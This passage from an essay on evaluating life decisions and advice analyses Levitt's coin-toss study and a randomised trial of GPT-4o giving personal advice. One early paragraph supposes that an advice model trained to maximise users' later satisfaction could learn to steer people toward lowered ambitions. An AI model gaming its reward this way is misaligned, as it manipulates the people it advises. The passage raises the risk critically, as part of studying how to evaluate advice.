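Having a child scores higher if a is below one half. The answer therefore depends on how much her present self counts, which surveys of satisfaction can't determine, just as arrest records can't determine the loss weight. The method also needs a common scale for the different selves, which may be as hard to justify as a common scale for different people.

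Later satisfaction is an especially risky measure for a machine that gives advice. If developers train it to maximise people's satisfaction a year later, it may learn to recommend whatever most reliably makes them content with what they got, such as a life that lowers their ambitions. An evaluator can be more confident in a choice that the person favours both before and after making it, and would also have favoured after choosing otherwise. Someone who gives up heavy drinking may have wanted to stop and may still be glad they did. Had they kept drinking, they might have wished they had stopped.

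### Letting a coin decide

In January 2013 the economist Steven Levitt opened a website where people who couldn't make up their minds could toss a virtual coin. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) analyses 22,511 tosses on questions ranging from growing a beard to getting a divorce. Outsiders rated ten of the questions as important, including whether to quit a job, end a relationship or have a child. Two months and six months later, Levitt asked people what they had done and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10.

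On important questions, people who made a change were about 1 point happier after six months than people who didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so Levitt compared people whose coin came up heads, which meant "make a change", with people whose coin came up tails.

Heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to make an important change. Levitt's results imply that, after six months, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on average. If the toss affected happiness only by affecting what people did, the 11 in every 100 whose choice it changed must account for the whole difference. Their average gain is then

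0.24/0.112 ≈ 2.15 points,

with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4. The estimate at two months was only 0.55, which chance could explain.

Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. Suppose that getting heads raised people's happiness by 0.1 points whatever they did, perhaps because it made a new life seem possible. That alone would add about 0.9 points to the estimated gain from making a change. The results for single questions show how fragile the method is. Two months after the toss, heads had barely affected whether people moved house, and the estimated effect of moving was a gain of 56 points on a scale that goes up to 10.

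Levitt looked for other biases by surveying friends or relatives whom some participants had named. By their reports, people who had obeyed the coin were more likely to answer the two-month survey (86% against 80%). Levitt estimates that this might account for a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour. He found no sign that happy people were especially likely to answer if they had got heads. He also hoped to check the gain in happiness against the friends' ratings, but he had too few ratings to rule out any reasonable hypothesis, according to the earlier version of the paper, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), which calls the results "merely suggestive".

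Even if the estimate is right, it applies to people who were so undecided that a coin could sway them, most of whom came to the study through the *Freakonomics* podcast and similar media. In the press release *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt goes further and advises anyone who can't decide to choose the option that involves change. As in the hospital example, some people may have ended up worse off even though the average rose. The study also measured only the happiness of the person who tossed the coin. Ending a relationship apparently raised that person's happiness by 2.7 points after six months, but the study didn't measure the effect on the former partner.

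The study provides almost no evidence about Paul's example. Only 181 people answered the six-month survey about having a child, and hardly any who decided to have one after the toss could have given birth by then.

Another result bears on whether people's approval of a choice is a good measure of how good the choice was. On less important questions, such as whether to diet or join a gym, making a change because of the coin had no detectable effect on happiness. But it raised people's average answer on whether they had made the correct decision by 0.29, on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct). So people can become more satisfied with a decision without becoming detectably happier.

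A coin toss also contains no information about anyone's job or marriage. If people were happier after heads, a machine could achieve at least as much by advising everyone who is undecided to make the change, without learning anything about them. To show that a machine gives good personal advice, an evaluator should therefore compare it with a crude rule like this one as well as with people's own choices.

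### Advice from a language model

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in July 2025 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the trial, 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants first chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and the researchers then assigned them at random to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem, with different instructions to the model, and the ninth talked about a hobby or interest.

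Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice, against 59.5% in the hobby group, where the model also made suggestions. People were no more cautious when more was at stake, following over 60% of the advice that the researchers' grading software classed as high-stakes.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, health and similar matters into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot improves well-being in the moment. Luettgau and colleagues saw a similar improvement after the hobby conversations, but it had faded by the follow-up.

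Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share of users who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also improved well-being at follow-up by 0.05 compared with the other advice groups, but not compared with the hobby group.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. The same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies, so the difference may not show that the advice was good. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better a few weeks later.

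The paper's full title says that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", which is a stronger claim than the design supports. Every participant talked to a chatbot, and most people in both conditions took some advice from it. The trial therefore shows that discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o did no more for well-being than discussing a hobby with it. It doesn't show how people would have felt if they had kept the problem to themselves or asked a friend. An evaluator also can't divide the difference in well-being by the difference in advice-following, as Levitt did with his coin, because people in the two conditions received different kinds of advice.

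An average effect near zero could also hide gains for some people and losses for others. Luettgau and colleagues looked for serious harm by counting people whose depression or anxiety became clearly worse, and found rates of around 6% to 8% in every group. But the hobby group had only about 250 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points.

The trial had other limits. People reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice. A filter blocked potentially harmful messages, although the model produced few. The researchers tested a single conversation with a model version from May 2024. Two or three weeks is also a short time to judge a change of career.

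Comparing the machine's judgement with people's own would require a different design. Each participant could write down what they planned to do. The machine could then make a recommendation for everyone, and the researchers could show it to only a random half, much as the Dane County trial did with its risk score. Among people whose plan differed from the recommendation, comparing outcomes between the two halves would show whether seeing it made them better off on average. If the choice was whether to have a child, the researchers would also have to decide whether to judge the outcome by what participants valued before the choice or by what they came to value afterwards.
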